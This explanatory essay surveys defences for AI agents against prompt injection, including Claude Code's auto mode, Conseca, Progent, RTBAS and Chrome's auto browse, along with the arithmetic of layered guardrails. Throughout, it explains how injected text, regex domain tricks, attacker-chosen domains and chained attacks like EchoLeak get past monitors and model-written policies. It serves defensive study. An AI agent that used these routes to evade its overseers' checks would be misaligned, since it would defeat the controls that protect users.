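Products such as Claude Code and Google Chrome combine fixed rules with learned monitors. How well a combination works depends on which part makes the final decision and whether an attacker can influence what the monitor reads. Narisetty and colleagues compared seven defences that act outside the agent's model. In six of them, fixed code makes the final decision on each action, although a model may have written the policy that the code enforces.

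### Rules for clear cases and a model for the rest

Claude Code's auto mode sends a tool call to its monitor only if no fixed rule has already allowed it. This saves time and computation, because most calls are harmless and a rule can approve them immediately. But the monitor's decision is final for the calls it receives, so an attacker who finds the right wording can still get a dangerous call approved.

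Either the fixed rules or the monitor checks each call, but not both, so their misses add up. In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, the rules caused almost half of the misses and the monitor caused the rest.

Fixed bans can limit the damage from a fooled monitor if they apply before it runs. In auto mode, according to Anthropic, a user's own permission rules take effect first, so a ban on a particular command holds even if the monitor would have allowed it. The mode's ban on leaking data is weaker because it is an instruction to the monitor never to approve a leak, which works only if the monitor recognizes the leak.

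A payment assistant could use the same arrangement. Rules might allow payments under €50 to known suppliers, forbid any payment over €5,000 and leave the rest to a monitor. A forged invoice for €1,240 would reach the monitor, which has no good evidence about the account number. The ban would still limit the loss from each mistaken payment to €5,000.

### A model writes the policy and code enforces it

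A developer can instead use a model to write the rules and leave every decision about an action to code. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, describe Conseca, a system that writes a new policy for each task. They argue that no fixed policy suits every task, because deleting email is appropriate when the user wants to clear out trash but not when the user wants a summary. Conseca works as follows:

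1. The developer decides which information to trust, such as usernames, email addresses and the names of files.
2. A model reads the user's request, the trusted information and the tool descriptions. It writes a policy and gives a reason for each rule in plain language.
3. Ordinary code checks every tool call against the policy. If it blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

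In one example, a user named Alice asks the agent to find her unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The policy lets the agent send email only from Alice, only to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting email because the task doesn't require it.

On 20 file and email tasks, the agent completed 14.0 on average without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed about as many, 12.2, under a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none under one that blocked all changes. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email asking the reader to forward all messages about urgent security problems. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort email. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The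 test used a single planted email and 20 tasks written for the purpose, so it demonstrates the idea but provides little evidence of how often it would fail.

The model that writes the policy is as vulnerable to hostile text as any other. Conseca withholds email bodies and file contents from it, but the prototype treats file names and email addresses as trusted, and strangers can sometimes choose these. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that an email address can be long enough to contain an instruction. Trusting less information makes the model harder to manipulate but gives it less context for writing the policy. For example, if the user asks the agent to do whatever the manager's email requests, the model has to write the policy without seeing the request.

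The model can also make mistakes without an attacker. Conseca's rules are text patterns, which are easy to get slightly wrong. For example, a pattern that looks for `@work.com` anywhere in an address also accepts `eve@work.com.example.net`, which is on someone else's domain. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* tested 33 working attack variants, some of which used tricks like this, against several deterministic monitors. Simple checks on arguments would have admitted 18, more careful checks 6, and a monitor that tied each permission to the user's task 1.

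Conseca also judges each action separately. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* points out that an agent under an attacker's control could predict the policy and combine steps that each look harmless.

Progent lets a model revise the policy as the agent works. The model then has to read tool results, which brings back the risk that Conseca avoids by using only trusted information. Shi and colleagues limit this risk in three ways. They require approval for added permissions. They have the model decide from the tool call alone, before it reads the result, whether the result could justify an update. They also let organizations write permanent bans that no model-written policy can override. When all added permissions were approved automatically, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 5% of the time, whichever model wrote the policy.

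These limits stop hostile text from adding permissions unnoticed, but not from removing them. Suppose the policy lets the agent message anyone on Slack, and a hostile document causes the model to allow messages only to the attacker. The new policy allows less than the old one, so Progent applies it without asking for approval. The agent gains no permissions, but it can no longer send the user's legitimate message.

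*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a similar system that writes policies in Cedar. Ordinary code rejects a policy that refers to something that doesn't exist in the system, and if the policy engine fails, the system blocks the agent's action. These checks catch malformed policies, but a well-formed policy can still permit an action it should forbid.

### A model decides which labels matter

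Information-flow systems such as FIDES treat everything in an agent's context as having influenced its next decision, so they block a lot of harmless work. In *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), developers label the data as in those systems, but before each step a learned screener selects the parts of the conversation that matter for that step, and only the labels of those parts carry over.

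The screener reads the whole conversation, including any hostile text, so an attacker could try to make it ignore the text that is steering the agent. A tainted decision would then count as trusted. To limit this risk, RTBAS uses ordinary code to join the labels of the parts the screener selects and to hide from the agent everything whose label is more restrictive than the joined label.

If the screener wrongly decides that a stranger's email doesn't matter, the agent chooses its next call without seeing the email, and that call counts as trusted. If the screener selects the email instead, the agent can read it, but the call counts as untrusted and may need the user's confirmation. A wrong choice can therefore make the task fail or ask the user for an unnecessary confirmation, but it can't turn the email's instructions into a trusted call.

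As a result, even a fairly inaccurate model is usable. One of the two screeners is a small neural network that uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly each piece of input affects a model's output. It was right on only 81% of its test data. Its errors here mostly cause inconvenience, but it would be a poor choice for approving payments.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policy. When no attack was present, utility fell by 7.4% with the neural network as the screener and by 10% with a language model. The loss was much larger on Slack tasks, where the agent completed 33% and 22% of tasks with the two screeners. Many of these tasks require the agent to act on what it reads on a website, and the test skipped every call that would normally need the user's confirmation. In banking, the average task took 8.7 or 9.7 seconds, depending on the screener, compared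 with 4.4 without RTBAS.

Hiding text corrects for the screener's mistakes, but it doesn't help when the text is mislabeled. In one office task, the injection was in text that the user had supposedly written, so it counted as trusted and RTBAS did not track it.

### A rule limits what the monitor reads

A fixed rule can also protect a monitor that makes the final decision by keeping hostile text away from it. In auto mode, Anthropic removes tool results, the agent's prose, and the descriptions that the agent attaches to its tool calls, leaving only the part of each call that will run.

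Some hostile text can still reach the monitor in a call's arguments. If a fooled agent copies a paragraph from a web page into an email, the monitor has to read that paragraph to judge the email. Removing the arguments too would leave the monitor with almost nothing to judge.

### Google Chrome's agent

Google's browser agent combines several of these arrangements. Parker described the design in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (December 2025). Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* reported the launch of the feature, called auto browse, on January 28, 2026.

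Browsers normally keep websites apart, so that a hostile page can't read the user's email in another tab. An agent that works across sites while the user is logged in could break this separation if an attacker took control of it. Chrome uses the following checks to prevent this:

- **Limits on sites.** The design gives each task one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A model decides whether a new site is relevant to the task, and the browser enforces the lists. For example, it can hide an advertisement from an unlisted site.
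- **A check on addresses.** Fixed code allows the planner to open only known, public web addresses, so that the planner can't compose an address containing private data.
- **The User Alignment Critic.** A second model receives a description of each proposed action, without any unfiltered page content, and rejects actions that don't serve the user's goal. The planner can then try again, and it can hand control back to the user after repeated failures.
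- **A scan for injections.** A classifier checks every page the agent sees and can stop actions based on hostile content.
- **Confirmation by the user.** Fixed code asks before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks. Chrome also asks before signing in with a saved password, and the agent tries to pause before purchases, payments and messages.

The lists of sites are in effect a policy written by a model. That model doesn't see web content, so a page can't influence it directly, but the planner that proposes the sites does. An attacker who controls the planner could register a domain whose name suits the task and have the planner propose it. If the model accepts the domain, the browser will enforce a list that includes the attacker's site. The lists also can't prevent harm on a site that belongs on them. If a hostile review leads the agent to put the wrong product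 in the basket, only the critic or the user can catch the mistake.

The first version kept only the full design's list of sites where the agent may act. Parker says Google wanted to see how the limits affected users' tasks before adjusting them. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the same critic and site limits, along with additional rules for companies. Bans on transferring sensitive data now cover agents as well as employees, and an agent can't reach data that its user has no permission to see. Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives attack success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much each check contributes.

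### When both layers miss

Suppose one guardrail misses 7% of dangerous actions and another misses 10%, and an action takes effect only if both miss it. If their failures are independent, the combined miss rate is 0.07 × 0.10, or 0.7%. If every action that gets past the better guardrail also gets past the other, it is 7%, and the second guardrail adds nothing. In general:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

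A few shared blind spots can cause nearly all the failures. Suppose neither guardrail can detect a kind of attack that makes up 5% of all attacks, and their other failures are independent. Together they then miss about 5.1% of attacks, seven times what they would miss if all their failures were independent. Halving the second guardrail's miss rate to 5% would barely help, because both would still miss the shared 5%.

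Developers can measure how much the guardrails' misses overlap by testing both on the same attacks. Anthropic's study of paid testers provides such data for a person and a monitor. Auto mode allowed 12.1% of the dangerous commands that testers approved, about three times the 4.2% it allowed of those they refused, presumably because some commands looked harmless to both.

Simulations can make layers look more independent than they are. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, a single simulated injection succeeded 6.6% of the time against a detector combined with marked-up text, about 4% against a strict deterministic monitor, and 0.3% against both layers together. The combined rate is roughly what we would expect if the layers failed independently, but the simulation decided at random whether the model obeyed an injection, so that independence was partly built into the simulation.

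When the simulated attacker could try up to 25 times, the monitor let through 8% of campaigns with or without the detector. That result depends on the assumption that detectors weaken as an attacker keeps trying, which the paper's test on one real model contradicted. When the attacker fully controlled the model, 23.1% of attacks succeeded with or without the detector. Adding the detector also lowered the share of harmless tasks completed from 98% to 93%.

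Two models that read the same text are likely to fail together, especially if they come from the same family, because an injection that works on one may work on the other. Chrome's planner and critic are both built on Gemini. The critic doesn't receive the page, so an injection is less likely to compromise both, but they could still misinterpret the user's request in the same way.

A rule and a monitor can also fail together if they rely on the same false information. For example, a false account number in the supplier database would get past a rule that checks the database, and probably also past a monitor that receives the entry as evidence.

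A learned detector of injected text and a fixed limit on where an agent can send data rely on different information, so they are less likely to fail together by accident. But attackers can look for a way past each in turn. In the 2025 EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a hostile email could get past a learned filter and then leak private data through a destination that the fixed limits allowed. Multiplying the two miss rates underestimates the chance that such an attacker gets past both, even if the failures have no common cause.

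Anthropic makes a reasonable case that auto mode's two learned layers strengthen each other. An injection has to get past the detector that scans tool results, then make the agent produce a call that passes the monitor, whose input excludes the injection. But Anthropic doesn't report how often both layers miss the same attack.

A second layer also adds false alarms if either layer can block an action. If the two layers independently block 2% and 3% of harmless actions, together they block 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 4.9%. Extra checks also take time and computing. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast all at once. Some that act while the agent is working cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent.

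### The dispute over the default

A developer who combines rules and learned monitors still has to decide which one protects users by default. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) wants coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that deterministically restricts file access and network connections. He doesn't trust protection that relies on AI, because its answers can vary.

Willison gives the example of an exception in auto mode's default instructions that lets the agent install software the project already lists. If the list doesn't specify exact versions, the agent may install a malicious new release. He points to an attack of this kind on the package LiteLLM that same morning. A sandbox that allows downloads from the same source wouldn't prevent the installation either, but it could stop the malicious code from reading passwords elsewhere on the computer or sending them to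 an unlisted address. Johann Rehberger's attack on auto mode also supports Willison's position.

Anthropic agrees that sandboxes are safe but says they need a lot of maintenance. Someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the user's own machine breaks the isolation. Zhu and colleagues' tests of network isolation support the point that isolation leads to lost work.

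Anthropic also argues that people remove protections that interrupt them. It reports that 62% of users have at some point either switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Most of these rules covered programs such as `python`, which can run almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

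These figures are good evidence against relying on permission prompts, but weaker evidence against sandboxes, which can block an action without asking anyone. A sandbox also makes careless approvals less dangerous, because a user who approves every `python` command inside one still hasn't given the agent access to files and addresses outside it.

The two protections can also work together. If an agent is allowed to reach a server, a sandbox won't stop it from deleting a colleague's branch there against the user's wishes, but a monitor might. For someone who would otherwise switch off all checks, auto mode is a clear improvement, and Anthropic stresses this comparison. For an agent that runs unattended on a computer full of passwords, Willison's case is stronger, because the sandbox still limits the damage when the monitor is wrong. The best default for everyone else depends largely on how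 many people would turn off a sandbox once it blocked something they needed, and neither Willison nor Anthropic gives a figure for that.
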